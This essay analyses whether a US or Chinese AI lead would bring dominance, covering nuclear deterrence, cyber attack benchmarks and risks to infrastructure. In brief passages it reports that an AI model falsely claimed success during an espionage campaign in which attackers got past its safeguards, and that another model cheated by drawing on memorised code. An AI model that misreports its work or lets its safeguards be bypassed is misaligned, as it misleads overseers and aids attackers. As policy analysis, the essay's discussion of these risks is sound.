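A hotline would not change the incentives that make countries race, either. The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, which suggests that a lead can help diplomacy even when it does not slow either country down.

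Sharing safety methods requires much less trust than a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI, since neither country gains if the other loses control. Unlike a lock on a warhead, however, a better way to make an AI system follow instructions also makes the system more useful, so each government may hesitate to share its best methods.

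## The case that a lead confers less power than feared

Sceptics doubt that a country could dominate its rival by leading in AI. They argue that a leader needs time to turn AI into wealth and weapons, and may fail to do so, while rivals copy it and catch up. They also argue that nuclear weapons would still protect a country with worse AI. If they are right about nuclear weapons, there is less reason to race for dominance or to attack a leader before it is too late.

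### Turning AI into power

CNAS doubts that a country could always turn AGI into power, and James Fearon gives some of the reasons in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. If an AI system invented an excellent way to fight with drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories, organise production and teach military units to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions, made by people who want different things and don't share everything they know. AI has done very well at narrow problems such as predicting protein shapes, but Fearon thinks that changing what large organisations do is a different kind of problem. He expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and thinks this depends more on government and society than on the AI itself.

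The American armed forces can take more than a year to certify an AI supplier and its model, according to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That is longer than the American lead in AI, so China could cancel out the lead by approving models faster, although nobody outside China knows how quickly its forces approve software.

The difficulty of putting AI to use is a good objection to forecasts about warships, missiles and economic growth. It applies much less to software, because a government could use a new hacking tool within days. A frightened government might also drop most of its procurement rules, and capable AI could speed up the design of factories. If the leader's advantage kept growing, delays would not help the trailing country for long, because the leader would still have new weapons years before its rival.

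### Rivals that copy

If turning an AI capability into weapons takes years, rivals have time to copy it. Suppose the leader needs three years to build weapons around a new capability, and its rival gets the same capability after eight months, through distillation, espionage or its own research. The rival can start on its own weapons more than two years before the leader finishes. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The Cipher Brief observes that AI developers constantly replicate one another's advances, and puts the American lead at only two to three months, which is less than most estimates.

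China has so far stayed within months of the frontier, which supports this argument, though secrecy or automated research in the United States could widen the gap. Copying makes a lasting monopoly unlikely, but the trailing country would still depend on nuclear deterrence for protection in the months before it catches up.

### Second-strike capability

A country has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It can get one by hiding its missiles, moving them around, burying them, or building more than an enemy could destroy. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they have since updated, estimate that the United States had about six times as many usable warheads as China at the start of 2026:

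| Warheads | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,770 | 34 |
| In storage or reserve | 1,930 | 586 |
| Total usable | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 0 |

Fearon thinks that this ratio matters much less than whether some of China's weapons would survive an attack. He points to North Korea, whose population is 7 percent of America's. Before 1945, a country that weak would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today it has about 60 warheads, and the United States can neither invade it safely nor make it disarm. (North Korea could also bombard Seoul with ordinary missiles, so nuclear weapons are not its only protection.)

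He compares great-power conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more. By this logic, an AI boom that made the American economy four times as large as China's would still not allow American troops to march into Beijing unless the United States could destroy China's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them in flight.

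Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 475 Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, and think that more than 300 of them may have missiles assigned. Some of China's launchers are vehicles that can hide in mountain tunnels, and others are silos in the northern deserts. China also has missile submarines and a few nuclear-armed bombers. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

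China's weakness is readiness, because it stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers and would need time to bring them together. Kristensen and colleagues expect a period of rising tension to provide that time, but a completely unexpected attack would not. In early 2024, reports emerged that American intelligence had found evidence of corruption in China's rocket forces, including silo lids that did not work properly.

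If China led in AI, it would face a harder task than the United States does now. The United States has nearly three deployed warheads, many of them at sea, for every warhead in China's entire stockpile. China would need either a much larger arsenal or a way to disable American forces without nuclear weapons.

### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

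0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6 percent.

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. Against 300 launchers, it needs 99.96 percent.

These figures change completely if the launchers tend to survive or fail together. An AI system might find a software flaw that all of them share, or a way of tracking vehicles that works on every vehicle. In each row of the table, a launcher has a 95 percent chance of destruction, and an average of five survive:

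| How the outcomes are related | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% |
| The attack goes well half the time (99.9% per launcher) and badly half the time (90.1% per launcher) | 45% |
| The attack destroys either all of them or none | 95% |

Anyone who relies on the first row therefore underestimates the danger from a single method that works against every launcher. But correlation also makes the attacker depend on a few assumptions, and if one is wrong, most of the launchers may survive. In the last row, a failed attack leaves all 100 intact.

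Fearon emphasises that nobody could test such an attack realistically. A government can fire practice missiles to learn how often they fail, but it cannot rehearse destroying another country's entire nuclear force. An AI system could run simulations, but they would rest on untested assumptions. A president told that an attack had a 95 percent chance of complete success would have no good way to tell whether the true figure was 50 percent.

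Having several kinds of weapon also protects a country from any single weakness. If an attacker needs separate methods for silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and each has an 80 percent chance of working completely, the chance that all three work is 51 percent.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect advanced AI to be able to locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers. It could do so through sensor fusion, which combines satellite images, radio signals and underwater recordings into one picture. The attacker would have to find every target and track them all until its weapons arrived. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, argues that this problem may be too complex for any computer, even a quantum one.

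Geist's argument is a reason for doubt, but it is not conclusive, because a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases, and an approximate answer might be enough for an attacker. However, an approximation that missed 2 percent of China's launchers could leave several missiles aimed at American cities.

Decoys would make the search harder. Suppose China hides 100 real launchers among 300 dummies, and an attacker that cannot tell them apart has enough weapons for 200 targets. About 50 real launchers would escape. AI could help the attacker spot the dummies, but it could also help China build more convincing ones.

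A crew can also choose its next hiding place at random, so that no AI system could predict the choice from the crew's habits. But this would not help a crew that the enemy was already following. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, countries could station their submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not hunt them.

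### Missile defence

A country that could shoot down every incoming missile would not need to find the launchers. Fearon considers such a defence even less likely than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add cheap decoys to overwhelm the defence. It can also avoid using missiles by sending underwater drones into ports or smuggling small nuclear devices into cities. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop, and that in October 2025 it tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it says flew 14,000 kilometres.

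But the leader would not need a perfect defence if it could also destroy most of its rival's launchers first. Suppose a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, every surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the defence stops 90 percent of the warheads. If all the outcomes are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ = 61 percent.

The same strike without any defence had a 0.6 percent chance of preventing retaliation. An imperfect strike combined with an imperfect defence is far more dangerous to the victim than either alone.

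China can reduce the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation by building more missiles or putting more warheads on each. The chance falls to 22 percent with 300 launchers, or to 26 percent with 100 launchers that carry three warheads each. Few leaders would accept a 39 percent chance of losing a city, let alone 78 percent, unless they thought the alternative was worse.

Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands, or start a war if the police found it. Fearon concedes that a new round of nuclear arms competition would be costly and risky even if it restored deterrence.

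### Disrupting command systems

The country with the lead might use AI to block its rival's launch orders instead of destroying its missiles. A single cyberattack that kept orders from reaching every launcher would be the kind of correlated failure that makes a disarming strike plausible. Rendall and colleagues think AI might improve cybersecurity but could also create new threats to nuclear command systems.

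Fearon recommends air-gapping, or keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks. This protection is incomplete, since Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reached machines that had no internet connection. Submarines and some mobile launchers also have to receive orders by radio. To protect those orders, Fearon suggests strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

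He adds that any disruption would probably be temporary. An attacker would still have to overthrow its rival's government, or find and destroy all the weapons it had cut off, before the rival restored communications.

He admits that he does not know what anyone could do if AI brainwashed or blackmailed the people who control the weapons, but says that such power would create problems well beyond nuclear deterrence. He also objects to assuming that AI could have any ability that physics allows. If it could do anything, he says, governments should destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, because they could not trust even their own leaders with that power.

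### What nuclear weapons would not protect

Fearon makes a strong case that a lead of months would not let either country conquer the other. The countermeasures he describes mostly use existing technology, and China has been expanding its nuclear forces for years. His case is weaker if superintelligence arrives suddenly, because the trailing country might not have time to build decoys or redesign its communications. He says his arguments don't depend much on when AGI arrives, but accepts that an early arrival could be more destabilising.

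A nuclear threat is believable only when a country's vital interests are at stake. A government would hardly start a nuclear war over a sabotaged data centre, so nuclear weapons may not stop the leading country from quietly holding back its rival's AI. They also do little for the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where improved sensors can detect them. Drones have helped hold up Russian advances in Ukraine, which fits that view.

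He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument does not apply to loss of control. The Chinese missiles that can deter the American government would not necessarily deter an AI system that did not care what happened to American cities.

### Forces on alert

A government that feared a disarming strike might make its forces quicker to fire, even if such a strike would fail. The Pentagon thinks that China intends to adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon bases this judgment on China's new silos, its early-warning satellites (probably five by early 2025) and its exercises. In a November 2021 drill, a battalion heard that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander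 ordered an immediate launch.

Kristensen and his co-authors do not consider this proof of a new policy. The battalion may have had only conventional missiles, and China could simply want its forces to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. They also point out that the United States and Russia both rely on early warning so that they can launch before their missiles are destroyed, and that both insist this is stabilising.

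Fear of a rival's AI could make leaders more likely to act on a false alarm. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once a century on average and would certainly detect a real attack. If leaders put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.01) = 1 percent.

If they come to believe that their rival's AI has made an attack 100 times as likely, they should see a 50 percent chance that the same alarm is genuine. That gives them a much stronger reason to launch, even though the equipment is no worse.

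A non-nuclear strike could also lead to nuclear war. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its officials have said privately that it might use them if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A country that used its lead in AI to attack those forces with drones or conventional missiles could not rely on China's promise.

A trailing country has safer options, including more submarines, better decoys and sturdier communications. The growth of China's arsenal might even help, because leaders confident that enough missiles would survive have less reason to overreact.

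### AI in nuclear command

A government that expected an attack to kill its leaders or cut their communications might let a machine order the retaliation. The Soviet "dead hand" is a precedent, and an article in War on the Rocks raises the possibility that Russia could automate the use of nuclear weapons. An automatic system might survive an attack on the leadership, but it could mistake an accident for an attack. Rendall and colleagues add that an enemy might be able to manipulate the AI.

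New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons unlikely. This seems right for China at present. President Xi has purged senior officers of the rocket force, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would normally let the military hold nuclear warheads. A leader who guards his control that closely would probably not give it to software either. Kristensen and Korda report that nuclear-armed states are generally assumed to use AI mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, though secrecy makes this difficult to check.

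Both governments have said that humans will stay in control. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements:

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration | A human stays "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
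| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | Chinese government | Humans must take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons systems must be under human control |
| May 2026 | Trump administration | A human stays "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |

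Unlike the joint statement, the American statements of 2022 and 2026 also cover the information on which a president would act. Under the joint statement, an AI system could analyse the radar data, conclude that missiles were coming and recommend a launch, as long as a human made the decision. With only a few minutes to decide, that person might have little choice but to trust the system. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

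Neither country has accepted a broader international commitment. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded human control and oversight of command systems that include AI. The United States voted against it and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The American delegation had complained that another resolution on military AI in general risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

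Governments also disagree about what human control means, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) points out. China has published little about its nuclear command system, according to SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), so Washington would struggle to confirm that Beijing was keeping its word. The statements are still useful because they make it harder for either government to defend automation openly.

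### Dangerous weapons in more hands

Fearon worries less about governments than about terrorists, lone individuals and laboratory accidents. He thinks AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and perhaps eventually nuclear ones. He considers it obvious that if AI allowed anyone to design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Even if only one in 100 million wanted to, that would be 80 people.

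States have reasons not to use biological weapons, because their enemies could retaliate and the disease could spread to their own populations. A terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about either. Terrorists have so far found it hard to produce and deliver biological weapons on a large scale, but a contagious disease would remove much of that difficulty. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

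He also expects AI to help individuals, small groups and governments run influence campaigns. He doubts that AI could make a whole population believe whatever its owner wanted, and thinks it more likely to deepen distrust and division. That would make it harder for governments to organise a response to anything, including AI.

A lead over China would give the United States little protection from these dangers. Both countries have an interest in preventing such attacks, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They would find it harder to agree on controls this time, because scientists need much of the same knowledge to develop medicines and governments would struggle to detect forbidden work. But an engineered pandemic could kill people in every country, so the danger Fearon worries about may be more clearly existential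 than losing a war over territory.

### Whether China is racing

Some sceptics question whether China is racing to build AGI at all. Paul Triolo, like Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, considers the race largely an American story. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he describes how it began. AI safety researchers, he says, first proposed restricting compute to prevent misuse by anyone, and the focus shifted to China in 2021 and 2022. Officials in Washington were also becoming interested in "choke points", technologies they could withhold from China. These ideas led to the export controls of October 2022 and, in his account, to the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage.

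Triolo notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but now wants the United States to win one. Triolo also describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with few or no military links.

Chinese companies' business models give his view some support. According to The Cipher Brief, MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Z.ai earns more than 60 percent from services to businesses. Alibaba published its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud computing service. These companies compete fiercely with one another, which is hard to reconcile with a single state project.

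However, a company can sell products and still try to build AGI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to achieve it. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, although it is not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Triolo wrote before these findings. His claim about military links is also open to dispute, since the Pentagon lists several large Chinese technology companies as military-backed and China's armed forces are reportedly seeking Nvidia's best chips.

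Chinese companies are racing American ones to build better models, but there is no good public evidence that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build superintelligence. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a technology to spread through the economy, they probably agree with the sceptics that a short American lead is tolerable. Triolo fears that American policy could change their minds, and that Beijing might even act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

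## Whether a lead in offensive cyber capability could be catastrophic

A government can use a new hacking tool within days, so the sceptics' argument that AI takes years to turn into weapons is weakest for hacking. A lead of a few months could therefore matter in hacking before it matters anywhere else. In tests during 2026, American models broke into increasingly well-protected simulated company networks without human help. No public test has yet shown that a model can beat an alert security team or keep a country's electricity off for weeks.

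### The exposure window

Large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed. A country whose AI finds these flaws first can repair its own systems without disclosing the flaws in everyone else's. Both governments already have procedures that affect this choice. In the United States, a group of agencies decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, which lets the state learn of them early.

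Suppose the leading country's AI learns to find a new class of flaws. The trailing country gains the same ability six months later and then needs three months to repair its systems. It is exposed for

6 + 3 = 9 months.

The leader may need three months for its own repairs too, but it finishes them before its rival can exploit anything. The picture changes if repairs take longer than the lead:

| Time each country needs for repairs | Trailing country exposed for | Leading country exposed for |
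|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 0 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | 18 months |

Power and water companies keep equipment for decades and can often update it only during a planned shutdown, so the bottom row may be the most realistic for them. In that case the leader could do great damage, but for much of the time its rival could do the same in return. To benefit from a cyber lead, a country needs to make repairs quickly as well as have strong AI.

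The two countries also share a lot of software, so the leader can safely keep a flaw secret only if its own people don't use the affected product. When an American company fixes a flaw in its web browser, its Chinese users get the fix too. By most accounts, the NSA took the risk of keeping a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, before someone leaked its tool for exploiting it. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

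The nine-month estimate may also be too short. Newer models find flaws that older ones missed, so a country that always trails by six months is always exposed to the most recently discovered ones. Intruders who got in before a flaw was fixed may still have access afterwards.

### The tests of American models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most informative tests. It builds simulated networks and tells a model to attack them. One network, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model begins with access to the network, so the test does not cover getting in from outside.

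In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

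The rise from three successes to six could be luck. A model that always had a 45 percent chance of success would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. AISI's second network, which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete the attack on this network, and the May version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

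AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. With a six-month lead, a country's models could handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival's models could at the older rate (2^(6/8)), and 2.4 times as long at the newer rate (2^(6/4.7)). AISI warns that these estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that it has little data on how long those tasks take humans.

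Computing power also affects offensive capability. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two networks. The models got further when they could use more computation, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets. A country with five times as many chips could therefore get more out of the same model by letting it work for longer or on more targets at once.

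In a September statement quoted on Goryachev's blog, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Critical, the framework's highest level, covers models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

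The newest results come from Zero Energy, a harder network that AISI described at the start of December. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* give the results:

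| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck is a poor explanation for 12 wins out of 12, because a model with a success rate below 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of that result.

The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and it ran without one of Windows' main security features. Because of a configuration error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought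 it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* points out that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

### The cyber gap with China

In July, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On a longer test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

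Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards, and AISI tested it jointly with CAISI (2026), the American testing body. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. On average, however, it reached only step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

The gap looked much wider when the two institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2 percent on average, Kimi K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. This difference may matter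 more to an attacker than the overall score, because partly breaking into a system can be worth very little.

Two tests from the autumn point in different directions. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once, its best result so far for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, up to ten months earlier. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It would have no such help with secret military software. (Irregular has seen closed models do the same.)

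The other test favours China. In November, the Israeli firm A Security had models attack web applications that it had built with 14 planted flaws each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models, and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent. DeepSeek's cost per flaw was $0.81, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the test left out Anthropic's models. The American models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and included GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. Scores above 90 percent also suggest that the test was too easy to separate the best models.

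China has probably caught up on ordinary flaws in ordinary websites, and its models are cheaper to run. In the summer, it was still roughly four to seven months behind on long attacks and the hardest software. AISI's reported Zero Energy results cover three OpenAI models and no Chinese ones, so they cannot show whether the gap has widened since.

### Who gets the strongest models first

American developers now try to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave some of the world's largest technology companies early use of Mythos Preview so they could fix the flaws it found, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. OpenAI delayed Astra in August and offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its older model that refuses fewer requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)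 reports. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused to help them. OpenAI says it wants defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them.

Chinese defenders are at the back of this queue. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control. Restricted release also makes their exposure longer. Suppose an American company gives its partners a model four months before the public, Chinese developers need six months to match it once it is public, and Chinese repairs take three months. Chinese systems are then exposed for

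4 + 6 + 3 = 13 months.

Even if an American company regards those four months purely as a safety measure, a Chinese official could reasonably see them as extra time in which only Americans and their partners know where the flaws are.

Public reactions in China have been alarmed, including those of the state security minister and the analyst who likened Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun. Beijing could respond by building its own models faster, by copying or stealing American ones, or by replacing foreign software, as it has been doing in government offices for years. But if Chinese offices stop using Windows, they no longer benefit when Microsoft fixes flaws in it, and American agencies lose a reason to report flaws in the software those offices use instead.

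If China led and published its best model, American defenders and criminals alike could download it the same day. If it kept the model closed, American companies would have to wait for access, and under China's reporting rule its government would learn of flaws before foreign users did.

### What both governments already do

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run a largely automated espionage campaign against technology companies and government agencies. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection of analyses from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, people did as little as 10 to 20 percent of the work. At that rate, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic said the group had about 30 targets and broke into only a few, and that Claude sometimes falsely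 reported success.

The attackers used an American model. Jason Van der Schyff, one of the analysts, thinks they succeeded because they knew how to get past its safeguards, not because the model was unusually powerful. An American lead offers little protection if Chinese hackers can use the leading model too. Anthropic did not explain how it traced the campaign to China, so outsiders can't check that claim.

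Chinese access to American infrastructure is more serious than espionage. In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, got into several American telephone companies. China did this without a lead in AI. In April 2026, Western agencies also warned about the networks of hijacked devices that most China-linked hackers are thought to use to hide their activity.

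China denies the accusations, and its computer virus emergency centre called Volt Typhoon an invention of American intelligence. China also accuses the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees as responsible for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, and in October the state security ministry accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. The NSA rarely comments on such claims, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how it got into servers at the Chinese company Huawei. Each country probably has hidden access to some of the other's important systems.

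### How the damage could reach catastrophic scale

#### Long failures of essential services

Hackers have caused blackouts before, but only short ones. In December 2015, an attack that Ukraine blamed on Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The North American blackout of 2003, which began with an accident, affected some 50 million people, most of whom had power again within two days. People can cope with two days without power, but after several weeks, hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, water pumps stop, and shops cannot refrigerate food or take card payments.

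An attacker could cause a long blackout by destroying equipment that is slow to replace. Large transformers can take more than a year to arrive, and utilities keep few spares. It could also switch the power off again each time engineers restored it. Suppose restoration takes two days and the attacker needs 20 days to find a new way in. The region is then without power for

2 ÷ (2 + 20) = 9 percent of the time.

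If repairs take two days and AI finds a new way in after one day, the share of time without power rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67 percent. If AI also helps the engineers restore power in six hours, the share falls to 20 percent. It depends on the ratio of repair time to the time needed to break in again, and a country with the better model could be faster at both repairing and breaking in.

Failures in finance, communications and water would make one another worse. Banks need networks, networks need electricity, and power companies need working communications to restart the grid. Losing all of these services across a large country for a month could kill a great many people, though it would probably not be an existential catastrophe unless it led to something else.

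#### Escalation to war

The most likely way for a cyberattack to lead to something worse is by causing a war. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid cannot tell whether the intruder is there to watch, to deter or to attack, since all three look the same until the power goes off. It may also blame the wrong country. The government would be most afraid if the intruder had reached the computers that control its nuclear weapons.

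Damage can also spread further than the attacker planned. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program against Ukraine. It spread through international companies and caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. If it had shut down hospitals and power stations across a NATO country, the alliance would have had to decide whether this counted as a Russian attack.

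#### Criminals with open-weight models

The British business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in April that the worst cyberattacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled people. Open-weight models could remove that limit. Their safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that no laboratory can enforce restrictions on a model after people download it.

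Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, citing AISI's figure of four to six months for how far open-weight models lag. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put their arrival between January and March 2027. If they cost as much to run as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, a gang with $1 million could pay for about 6,000 attempts. The gang would first have to find its own way into real companies' networks, and most attempts would fail, but it would need only a few victims to pay.

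In 2021, one criminal attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast to shut it down for almost a week. Hundreds of such attacks in the same month could overwhelm the specialists who help victims recover. Criminals mostly want money, though, and have no reason to keep a country without power. A group that wanted mass casualties would be more dangerous, and neither government could count on deterring it. China would be at risk as well, because criminals can use a Chinese model to attack Chinese companies.

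### What limits the attacker

Hidden access is hard to keep. Companies replace computers, change passwords and install updates, often without knowing that they have locked out an intruder. Using a flaw tends to reveal it, and once defenders understand an attack, they can repair every other system with the same weakness. A country that wants to black out its rival at the start of a war has to keep renewing its access until then, and the rival could notice each time. In poorly watched networks, however, access can last a long time, as Volt Typhoon's did for five years.

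Defenders can use the same models. Two British pilot schemes used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for flaws in a copy of its own research platform, and found a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real systems, as the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* cautions, and this is a difficulty for attackers as well as defenders.

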